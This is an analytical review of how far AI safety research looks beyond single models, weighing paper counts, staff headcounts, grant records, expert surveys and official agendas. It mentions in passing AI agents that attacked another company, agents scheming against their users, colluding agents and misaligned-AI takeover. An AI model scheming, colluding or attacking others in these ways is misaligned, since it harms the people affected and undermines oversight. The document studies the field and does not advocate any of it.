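The share of safety papers that look beyond single models depends on whether governance counts as safety research. Suppose 70 papers study single models, 10 study groups of AI systems, and 20 study governance, such as audits, laws and company rules. The share is 30% if governance counts and 12.5% if it doesn't.

| Rule | Papers beyond the single model | Papers in total | Share |
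|---|---|---|---|
| Governance is safety research | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Governance is a separate field | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |

The result also depends on whether a paper can be in more than one category. Suppose four of the ten papers on groups of AI systems also propose a new training method. If each paper can be in only one category, a coder might put those four under training, and the lower share would fall from 12.5 to 7.5 per cent.

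The results also depend on which papers are counted, because fairness conferences and AI companies publish different work. Defining the field by institution, venue or funding would settle whether some papers belong in it, but each team drew its own boundary.

### Company papers from 2022 to 2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. To be included, a paper had to be about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and it had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who worked there. They assigned each paper to the best-fitting category based on its title and abstract.

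Four categories contained 69 of the 80 papers (86 per cent):

- **Human feedback:** 31 papers on better ways to train models with people's judgments.
- **Mechanistic interpretability:** 19 papers on explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings.
- **Robustness:** 10 papers on making systems behave well when they receive unusual inputs.
- **Safety evaluations:** 9 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities.

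Delaney and his co-authors found no paper specifically on multi-agent safety, meaning the risks from interactions between AI systems. They had included the category after consulting research agendas such as ARCHES. The companies, particularly DeepMind, had published on multi-agent interactions in general.

A category can be empty for reasons unrelated to the model-only view. For example, the companies also had no papers on controlling untrusted AI systems, although that work is as technical as interpretability. The finding on multi-agent safety is out of date, because Google DeepMind researchers released *Distributional AGI Safety* in late 2025, and it would belong in that category.

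The study cannot show how much other sociotechnical work the companies did, because Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out systemic safety (reducing risk by changing the context in which AI operates), technical work that supports governance, and ways of correcting systems after release. DeepMind's three-layer evaluation framework appeared during the period they covered, but they had no category for evaluations of users or society.

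They also considered whether a better reputation, compliance with regulation, or more useful products would give companies reason to do more of each kind of research in future. On that basis they expected multi-agent safety to progress slowly without outside funding or effort. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 has probably strengthened the first two reasons, since a developer whose agents attack another company faces bad publicity and official attention.

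### Papers about AI in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much wider definition of safety, which included policy and the effects of products already on the market. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at six American universities or five companies. The companies were Meta, Microsoft and the three that Delaney and his co-authors studied. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

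Each institution was credited according to its share of a paper's authors. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. After this adjustment, safety and reliability accounted for 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 per cent of the universities'.

The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of it before release. They published little on policy and governance or on risks after release. Strauss and colleagues found that research on the safety of agents, including groups of agents, was notably absent. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects they considered high-risk when AI is in use.

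| Subject | University papers | Share of all university papers | Company papers | Share of all company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
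| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Together, these subjects accounted for 6 per cent of university papers and 4 per cent of company papers, and Strauss and colleagues concluded that companies severely neglect them. But the percentages are of all papers on generative AI, so they are lowered by papers that nobody would expect to discuss hospitals or fraud, such as those about making a language model run faster.

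Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the eight subjects' share of safety papers. They report what proportion of the papers on each subject counted as safety research, from 18 per cent for finance to 94 per cent for copyright. Applying those proportions to the table gives about 114 safety papers, out of roughly 693 after the adjustment for authorship. That is 16 per cent, or slightly less if some papers appear under two subjects. On this measure the field appears to neglect these subjects considerably less, although 16 per cent is still a small share for eight subjects combined.

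The keyword search makes the individual rows unreliable. The medical terms were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could miss a paper about how patients use chatbots. The terms for influence on behaviour included "reward hacking", which can be a purely technical fault.

Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to identify which of the testing papers dealt substantively with AI in use, for example through a user study or live monitoring. The estimate was 15 to 35 per cent, but the models left many papers unclassified. The lower end is close to the 14 per cent of evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues placed beyond the capability layer in 2023.

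The study attributes the gaps to commercial incentives and to a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. Counting topics cannot test either explanation. Universities have no chatbot to protect from bad publicity, yet they also devoted only 6 per cent of their papers to these subjects. A simpler reason may be that outside researchers lack the data. For example, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations had two authors at Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving accredited researchers protected access to usage records, which would help whatever the cause of the gaps.

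### A broad field can still be technical

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) disputed the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two large academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and completed the search on 1 November 2023. They added papers found by following citations from 11 influential works. From 2,783 candidates they kept 383, most of them peer-reviewed.

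They sorted these papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or distorted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included theoretical work on machines that modify themselves and on malevolent superintelligence. The most common kind of contribution was a new algorithm tested on data. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs.

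Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety covers much more than existential risk and is a natural extension of older safety engineering. The first conclusion seems right, although their search for papers favoured it. One search term, "robust", is standard in research on noisy data, so the search was bound to find many papers on noise.

The second conclusion is only partly convincing. A classifier that copes with noisy data resembles a reliable component, and a system of reliable components can still fail, as the Mars Polar Lander did. A field can therefore cover many technical problems without studying the people and organisations around the technology. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh themselves say that sociotechnical AI safety needs further investigation.

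One of the review's rules excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one field of application and offered no broader lesson for AI safety. This makes sense for a review of general methods, but it probably removed sociotechnical work, because sociotechnical researchers often have to study one setting at a time. The review might have kept a new method for analysing hospital software, but would probably have excluded a study of how one hospital's nurses responded to the software's alerts.

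### Do safety and ethics researchers write together?

Much sociotechnical research comes from AI ethics, so its influence on safety depends partly on whether ethics and safety researchers work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who wrote papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025.

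They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. They called papers scoring 1 pure safety, papers scoring 0 pure ethics, and those in between mixed. Of the papers, 45 per cent were pure safety, 46 per cent were pure ethics and 9 per cent were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller measured *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-author links that joined people from the same field. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, this share was 83.1 per cent. Their separate figures for the two fields imply that, out of every 1,000 links, about 469 joined two safety authors, 362 two ethics authors, and 169 one of each. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half the links would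 have joined people from the same field.

This is evidence of separation, but it probably overstates it. An author's label comes from the same papers that create the links between authors. Two people whose only papers are two they wrote together will always get the same label, so their link will always count as homophily. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this does not solve the problem, because shuffling also breaks the connection between an author's label and the papers behind it.

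They also describe the links within each field as collaborations between authors focused exclusively on safety or ethics. Under their scoring, however, someone with only pure safety papers could never have written a paper with someone who had only pure ethics papers, so the 169 links across the divide must involve people who had published on both sides. These mixed authors made up 51 per cent of those with at least two papers, which doesn't fit well with the picture of two isolated communities.

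Roytburg and Miller next asked how much the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. Suppose Ana works on safety and Ben on ethics, and they have never written a paper together, but each has written one with Chen. The shortest path between Ana and Ben then runs through Chen. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors.

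The figure was still 52.9 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels, so most of the concentration has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. It arises because a few prolific people have a great many co-authors and connect almost everyone to almost everyone else.

The distances between authors also suggest a modest divide. Five or fewer links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when labels were assigned at random. But the same was true of only 15.0 per cent of ethics–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6 per cent of safety–safety pairs. By this measure, ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to one another. Part of the apparent gap may exist because ethics researchers are less connected in general.

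The classification of sociotechnical work depends on Roytburg and Miller's choice of keywords. They listed "sociotechnical perspective", "AI governance" and "economic displacement" as ethics keywords, and "AI arms race" and "multipolar dynamics" as safety keywords. A safety paper that used the phrase "sociotechnical perspective" would therefore count as mixed. Their instructions to the language model also defined safety as technical and placed governance and effects on society under ethics. The gradual disempowerment paper could not appear because the data did not yet include the 2025 proceedings of ICML, where it was published.

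### What "disengaged" means

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the contents of the AI ethics and AI safety literatures, using about 3,550 papers collected up to July 2025 and split almost equally between the two. The ethics half is everything published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 more, mostly from 35 organisations and from researchers listed in a 2024 survey of technical AI safety.

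A language model scored each paper on how directly it addressed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. High or low scores on the two scales gave four groups. *Disengaged* papers scored low on both, and *critical bridging* papers scored high on both. *Confrontation* papers addressed the other field mainly to reject its approach, while *coexistence* papers combined the two fields' concerns without discussing their disagreements.

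| Group | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Confrontation | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Coexistence | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The overall figure for disengagement, 95.4 per cent, includes safety papers that did not discuss ethics *as a field*, even if they measured a model's fairness and its effect on users' privacy. About a third of all safety papers referred to ethics in some way and were still counted as disengaged, so the figure does not mean that 95 per cent of safety papers ignore ethics or society. Most technical papers in any science don't discuss how their field relates to a neighbouring one.

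Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed the remaining 163 papers most closely, and most of the striking percentages in their study are shares of this group. One recurring theme was that technical protection works only under certain conditions and is not sufficient, which is close to the criticism of the model-only view. Based on the shares reported for each group, about 112 papers included this theme, which is 69 per cent of the 163 but only about 3 per cent of the whole collection. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many safety researchers agree, because the 163 papers were selected because they discuss the other field, and nobody looked for the theme in the rest.

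The rarest theme was that systems can be safe individually but unsafe together. Six of the 163 papers discussed it. About 23 discussed how competition can make safety a collective action problem, as in the development races that Critch and Krueger described.

A separate part of the study covered both collections and gave papers labels for the risks they addressed. A paper could have several labels. Four of the 56 labels for safety risks concerned groups of agents:

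| Label | Times used |
|---|---|
| Conflicting goals among agents | 66 |
| Failures of coordination | 66 |
| Social dilemmas and coercion | 42 |
| Collusion | 6 |

These 180 uses are about 5 per cent of the roughly 3,500 uses of safety labels. Another label, for systemic risks that accumulate, appears 114 times. Among the labels for ethics risks, the one for falling wages, job losses and mass unemployment appears only 15 times, and the one for loss of skills 9 times. The gradual disempowerment argument therefore had few close parallels in either literature, at least by mid-2025. Methods that involve affected people in design were common in ethics papers and almost entirely absent from safety papers.

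Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not compare the risk labels with anyone else's independent judgment, but they did check the model's engagement scores against their own on 272 papers. Agreement was only moderate at first (0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.68 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. Some of that rise may have occurred because the model's reasons swayed them even where its scores were wrong.

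The check included a random sample of only 100 papers classed as disengaged. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, the true error rate for such papers could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, which would add about 100 papers to the 163. Engagement would still be rare, but the exact percentages might change.

The study also reports that the wording of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers. This could be because safety researchers are studying more of the same subjects as ethics researchers or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, because researchers in both fields now use the same AI tools to write.

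### How far the estimates agree

The counts match most closely for research into groups of AI systems. There was none in the company papers from 2022 to 2024, and it accounted for about 5 per cent of the safety labels in the collection that ran to 2025. These figures are compatible because the company count put each paper in only one category and excluded multi-agent research that wasn't specifically about safety, while the later labels could apply to papers in which conflict between agents was a secondary subject.

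The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies are not independent. Strauss and colleagues reused data that Delaney and colleagues had collected from Anthropic and OpenAI, and *Bridging the Gap* includes every paper from *AI Safety for Everyone*. A paper that the earlier search missed could easily be missing from the later one too.

The counts measure different things, so they do not agree on a figure for sociotechnical research as a whole, and averaging them would not produce a meaningful one. The 16 per cent derived from Strauss and colleagues covers eight subjects that arise when AI is in use, and includes technical work on false answers. The 9 per cent of papers classed as mixed in *Mind the Gap!* have keywords from both lists, and such papers might be about fairness and robustness without mentioning any organisation. *Bridging the Gap* sets aside the idea of "sociotechnical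 AI safety", on the ground that it is still unclear what the term means in practice.

Several choices probably make the sociotechnical share look smaller than it is. Searches for "robust" and "align" return many technical papers, and excluding studies of a single application removes the kind of case study that sociotechnical researchers write. Allowing one category per paper hides work that combines a technical method with a study of users. Other choices raise the share. Including whole ethics conferences will bring in much research on institutions, although many of its authors wouldn't describe themselves as safety researchers. The 35 organisations in *Bridging the Gap* include the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which specialise in subjects beyond the single model.

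Because companies don't publish all their research, counts of published papers could overstate or understate the sociotechnical share of the field. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may keep safety research private if it would help attackers or competitors, and some of that research is about robustness or training. Publishing it would lower the sociotechnical share. But companies hold detailed records of how people use their products, and Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have legal and commercial reasons not to publish evidence of harm. If companies study those records privately, the published literature understates how much they know about users.

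All five studies also omit most or all of the discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Critch published the Production Web on LessWrong, and Christiano's main objections appeared in the comments, so a count of papers misses one of the central debates about interactions among many AI systems. Including forum posts would add sociotechnical arguments but might not raise their share, because the same forums carry a great deal of technical work on single models.

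## What headcounts, surveys and official agendas show about the field

Paper counts miss people who rarely publish, and they don't show what researchers worry about or what funders pay for. Headcounts, grant records, surveys and official agendas help fill these gaps, but they measure different things. A government can name a risk in a report without paying anyone to study it, and experts can rank a subject highly even though few of them work on it.

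### Counting people

According to a headcount from September 2025, about 600 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same compiler had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. By these estimates, technical staffing doubled in three years and non-technical staffing grew fivefold.

Some of that growth probably comes from better searching. The newer data suggest that technical staff grew by about 21 per cent a year, which implies around 350 people in 2022, not 300. The estimate of 100 non-technical staff in 2022 is more doubtful, because about 290 of the 489 on the 2025 list work at organisations founded in 2022 or earlier. Many of them may have joined after 2022, but the estimate probably missed a good number of people.

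The compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, then estimated each one's staff from its website. The technical list has 70 entries, including Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. More seriously, the method counts people at safety organisations, so it leaves out academics who work on safety in ordinary university departments. Readers also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing.

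People at the listed organisations disputed some of the numbers. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not 10. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the work credited to its 25 staff was relevant to governing very advanced AI. The total could be much too high or much too low, though the missing academics make an undercount more likely.

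The figures are also a year old. By one estimate, about 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, roughly twice the total headcount. Many of them may not find jobs in the field.

### Non-technical staff and sociotechnical researchers

The count of 500 non-technical staff is a poor measure of the sociotechnical part of the field. Of the 489 people on the list, 223 work at organisations labelled "governance", 161 at "research" organisations and 79 at advocacy groups. The rest do forecasting, support whistleblowers or monitor AI companies. The largest entry is the European AI Office, with 50 people. An official there who enforces the law, or an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI, may respond to problems that sociotechnical researchers have described, but neither job involves finding out how, for example, a hospital's use of a model leads to harm.

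Some people on the technical list do study such things. METR has 31 staff on the list, under evaluations. Its investigation of the Hugging Face incident examined a shared software repository and a badly designed benchmark as well as the agents. David Krueger's research group has 15 people and appears under "RL safety" (reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by reward), despite his work on ARCHES and gradual disempowerment. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report on multi-agent risks, appears on neither list.

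The list gives each organisation a single label, so any estimate of sociotechnical staff depends almost entirely on which labels one accepts.

| Who counts as sociotechnical | FTEs | Share of 1,109 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical groups labelled multi-agent, interdisciplinary or lock-in risk | 23 | 2% |
| The same groups, plus non-technical research organisations | 184 | 17% |
| The same groups, plus all non-technical staff | 512 | 46% |

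Only 11 of the 23 people in the top row are in groups labelled multi-agent. The count in the bottom row is certainly too high, because it includes every campaigner and regulator. The middle row includes 15 people at Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives grants, and leaves out Krueger's group and METR. A better estimate would require asking people what they work on.

### Grants by research area

Grant records might show priorities more clearly, since money spent on one project can't pay for another. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) collects 79 grants and government programmes, worth $763.6 million in all, from the field's beginnings to mid-2026. Field-building received $326.1 million, or 43 per cent. This category covers training programmes, funds that pass money on to others, and a large British government programme. Evaluations received $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025.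 Interpretability received only $1.04 million.

Grant totals can understate how many people work in a field, as the interpretability figure shows. The 2025 headcount lists about 120 people at organisations labelled interpretability, far more than $1 million in grants could employ for long. AI companies pay for much of this work themselves, and investors put $50 million into one interpretability company, Goodfire. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts such investments separately from grants. A small grant total for sociotechnical research would therefore not prove that few people do it. However, companies have less commercial reason to pay for studies of institutions than for tools that help them understand their own products.

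The categories are also too broad to separate work on models from work on their use. The AI Safety Fund, which the companies' Frontier Model Forum runs, is one funder of evaluations. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one recipient is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users. Another, Morgan State University, is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Both projects could count as evaluations, though only the second studies people using AI.

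*SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) uses even broader categories to classify the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, recommended for support that year. AI received 86 per cent of the money, but that category could include both a laboratory that trains models to be honest and a group that studies job losses.

### What experts ranked highly

The best evidence that experts value work beyond the single model is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, mainly researchers who had written notable papers in those areas, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew about and rated the areas within them.

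Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The *importance* statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage. The *tractability* statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a *promise* score, with a maximum of 25. An area that averages 5 for importance and 2 for tractability therefore scores 10, less than an area that averages 3.5 for both (12.25).

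Seventy-six areas received enough ratings to rank. All six areas of research on interactions among AI agents were in the top 18.

| Area of multi-agent research | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 8 |
| Safety and emergent abilities | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 11 |
| Transparency and communication | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 16 |
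| Collusion and collective behaviour | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 | 17 |
| Network effects and instability | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 | 18 |

Each of these ratings comes from four to seven people. If one of the seven who rated multi-agent evaluations had scored their importance one point lower, the topic would have fallen from seventh to tenth. That is a modest change, but the six results are not independent, because respondents rated whole categories and a handful of people probably produced all six.

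Those people may also have favoured their own subject, which O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. But experts don't always rate their own subjects highly. The few respondents who rated the theory of deep learning put several of its areas at the bottom of the table. The result is reasonable evidence that specialists in multi-agent safety consider their work urgent and feasible, but weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

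O'Brien and colleagues left governance, policy and studies of sociotechnical factors out of their survey because they wanted to compare technical interventions on a model or its immediate surroundings. The survey is therefore not evidence about sociotechnical research as a whole. The area closest to research on users was human-AI interaction and collaboration, which includes how AI changes people's decisions. It ranked 57th, with a score of 11.2 from four or five raters. Respondents seem to have cared much more about how AI agents affect one another than about how AI affects the people using it.

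Some of the most relevant areas have no rank because they received too few ratings, including every area of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. One of the unranked areas was the prevention of concentrated power, which is close to the concerns of the gradual disempowerment theorists. The definition of importance would have put that area at a disadvantage anyway, because people could lose most of their influence over government without 100 deaths or an economic loss.

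The respondents' backgrounds help explain these gaps. Of the 43 who answered questions about themselves, 84 per cent worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7 per cent in public policy or governance.

### A $10 million test

O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders pay for multi-agent testbeds within two years. About a year later, in June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the fund.

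In *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the Cooperative AI Foundation explains that focusing only on the safety and alignment of individual models is insufficient. It cites three works as the fund's inspiration, including its own report on multi-agent risks and *Distributional AGI Safety*, and says they build on earlier work such as ARCHES. The argument Critch and Krueger made there in 2020 has therefore helped to attract funding as well as citations.

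The fund's $10 million happens to match the sum in the survey's question about tractability, but the survey question was about what that money could achieve in one area, and the fund has to cover many. Grants can be as large as $1 million, so the fund could pay for ten grants of that size, or about 33 of $300,000 each. The funders planned to choose recipients in autumn 2026. Even if they spend all $10 million, that will be about a tenth of what *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records for evaluations.

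Google DeepMind describes four priorities:

- **Testbeds:** building realistic settings, such as virtual marketplaces, in which to study agents.
- **Agent networks:** finding out how groups of agents gain abilities or become unstable.
- **Infrastructure:** testing the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build reputations and make commitments.
- **Oversight:** monitoring agents already in use and limiting the harm they do together.

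All four go beyond the single model, but none covers how people in a company or government office work with AI. This research might help a hospital manager whose scheduling systems conflict, but would be less useful to a nurse who has stopped checking the waiting room because she trusts the software.

### What safety researchers fear

Interviews, unlike scores from 1 to 5, can show how researchers think a catastrophe would happen. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each to describe the most likely way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The most common answer was a takeover by a misaligned AI, which seven people accepted to some degree and two explicitly disagreed with.

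Others described ways society could fail. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, worried that banks, courts and other institutions would come to rely on AI systems that don't reliably follow society's rules. People would then lose trust in the institutions, as depositors do in a bank run. Before the gradual disempowerment paper appeared, Daniel Filan imagined machines running an economy that barely needed people, who would end up in something like a wildlife reserve. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 per cent, and the chance that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power at about 5 per cent.

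David Krueger, one of the interviewees, gave an answer that fits both the group that believes in takeover and the group that believes in structural risk. He thought the underlying problem was humanity's failure to coordinate, which would eventually produce something like the uncontrollable superintelligence in the usual takeover story. Because a researcher can believe that competition between companies will lead to a machine takeover, sorting people into these two groups can hide what they agree on.

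McLean did not raise every view in every interview, so the other eight people did not necessarily doubt the takeover story. He also chose people partly for their different opinions and found nobody available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation known for warning about misaligned AI. The interviews show that some people in the field had structural concerns by early 2024, but not how common those concerns were.

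People with fears about society did not necessarily favour research on society. When asked which research would reduce existential risk most, six people named mechanistic interpretability, the most common answer, although two were negative about it. Governance research was also a popular answer.

### A survey of leaders and the people it missed

In February 2026, before an invitation-only summit on existential risk, 59 attendees answered questions about how the community should use its resources. Forty-three of them (73 per cent) wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents slightly favoured devoting fewer resources to preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

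Respondents also chose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy most often. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. Taken alone, this suggests that the field's leaders have turned away from the model-only view.

The survey question was about what to add to current spending, so someone could consider technical research the most important work and still think it had enough money. Most of the favoured options are ways of persuading or governing people, which is different from studying how AI causes harm in an organisation. No test for misalignment could catch a dictator using a perfectly obedient AI, but preventing a seizure of power is a narrower aim than understanding how institutions might stop depending on people.

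The choice of respondents matters too. In a public discussion of the results, one critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and highlighted essays arguing for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk. A defender replied that attendees' votes soon determined which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the essays.

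Another participant listed five clusters of people who care about existential risk but fall outside the group that the critic had described. An attendee thought that about half of the five were decently represented at the summit. The participant who made the list claimed to belong to one of them, a multi-agent and sociopolitical cluster, but admitted that it wasn't very well defined. This makes the cluster hard to survey representatively. Its own members aren't sure who belongs to it, so researchers can't invite a fixed share of them as they could with a conference or a company.

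### The place of society in official agendas

Google DeepMind's official research agenda from April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divides severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms from interactions among people, organisations and AI systems in which no single one of them is at fault. The agenda concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It sets structural risks aside on the grounds that each may need its own solution, often involving new norms or institutions that an AI developer would struggle to create.

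Allan Dafoe, a co-author of this agenda, argued for the structural perspective with Remco Zwetsloot in 2019. The agenda is consistent with that argument, since it accepts that structural risks exist and identifies who is badly placed to solve them. This division of labour is reasonable, but the agenda leaves the work to other people without showing that they have the staff or money to do it.

DeepMind's April 2025 agenda is also a poor guide to the company's work as a whole, especially its interest in groups of agents. Other researchers there had already designed the three-layer evaluation framework, and *Distributional AGI Safety* followed within a year of the agenda. The company then helped pay for the multi-agent fund.

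*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed an international meeting in April 2025, divides technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. A small part of the agenda, within the last area, covers societal resilience, meaning how institutions and infrastructure can adapt to AI and withstand the harm it causes. The consensus does not rank these subjects, so the inclusion of a subject shows only that the participants considered it part of the field.

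The *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes further and makes systemic risks one of its three main groups, beside malicious use and malfunctions. However, the group covers different problems than it did in 2025. It then included jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. It now covers jobs and human autonomy, which includes people's growing reliance on AI for decisions and companionship. The newer version is closer to the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, but it gives less prominence to the companies and markets that worried Critch.

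### From naming a risk to paying for research

The British government has funded some of this work directly. In May 2024 it announced £8.5 million for research into *systemic AI safety*, the safety of the institutions and infrastructure in which people use AI. The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered grants of up to £200,000 each in the first round. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also received funding from the institute.

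The £8.5 million is a real commitment, but modest beside the institute's other spending. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts the institute's annual budget at about £50 million. Figures from the same dataset imply that the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that the institute runs with outside partners, has about £27 million, roughly three times the £8.5 million.

| Source | Place given to risks beyond the single model | Ranked against other work? | Money attached |
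|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2025 agenda | Names structural risks, then sets them aside | No | None |
| Singapore Consensus | Includes societal resilience | No | None |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Makes systemic risks one of three groups | No | None |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Include multi-agent work but omit sociotechnical factors | Yes: 7th to 18th of 76 | None |
| Multi-agent fund | Covers groups of AI agents | No | Up to $10 million |
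| British systemic safety grants | Cover AI within institutions and infrastructure | No | £8.5 million |

The two kinds of research that look beyond a single model have received different kinds of support. A few experts ranked research on groups of agents highly, and it has a dedicated fund, but the headcount includes only 11 people under that label. The international reports and a British grant programme include research on institutions and users, but the main ranking of research priorities left most of it out. Support for one kind is therefore not evidence of support for the other: the high rank of multi-agent security doesn't show that the field values studies of hospitals, nor does a chapter on jobs show that anyone is funding research on colluding agents.

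### The same few authors

The number of works on these subjects also makes the community behind them look larger than it is. Critch co-wrote ARCHES and TASRA and wrote the Production Web story. Krueger co-wrote ARCHES and the gradual disempowerment paper, gave a talk on sociotechnical safety, and was one of McLean's 17 interviewees. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both the gradual disempowerment paper and *Who's in Charge?*.

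The report on multi-agent risks links several groups that might otherwise look separate. Its authors include Jan Kulveit, who led the gradual disempowerment paper; Anka Reuel, who led the study of what developers report about social impacts; Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the idea of accumulative risk and co-wrote two of the reviews of the safety literature; and Iason Gabriel, who co-wrote DeepMind's three-layer framework.

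Because these works share authors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. Such overlap is normal in a young field and doesn't make the arguments wrong. The gradual disempowerment paper repeats a concern from ARCHES partly because Krueger helped write both. The researchers who apply STPA to AI are more independent, since they took their method from aviation and chemical engineering and mostly work with different colleagues. Their agreement that a safe component can be part of an unsafe system is therefore stronger evidence.
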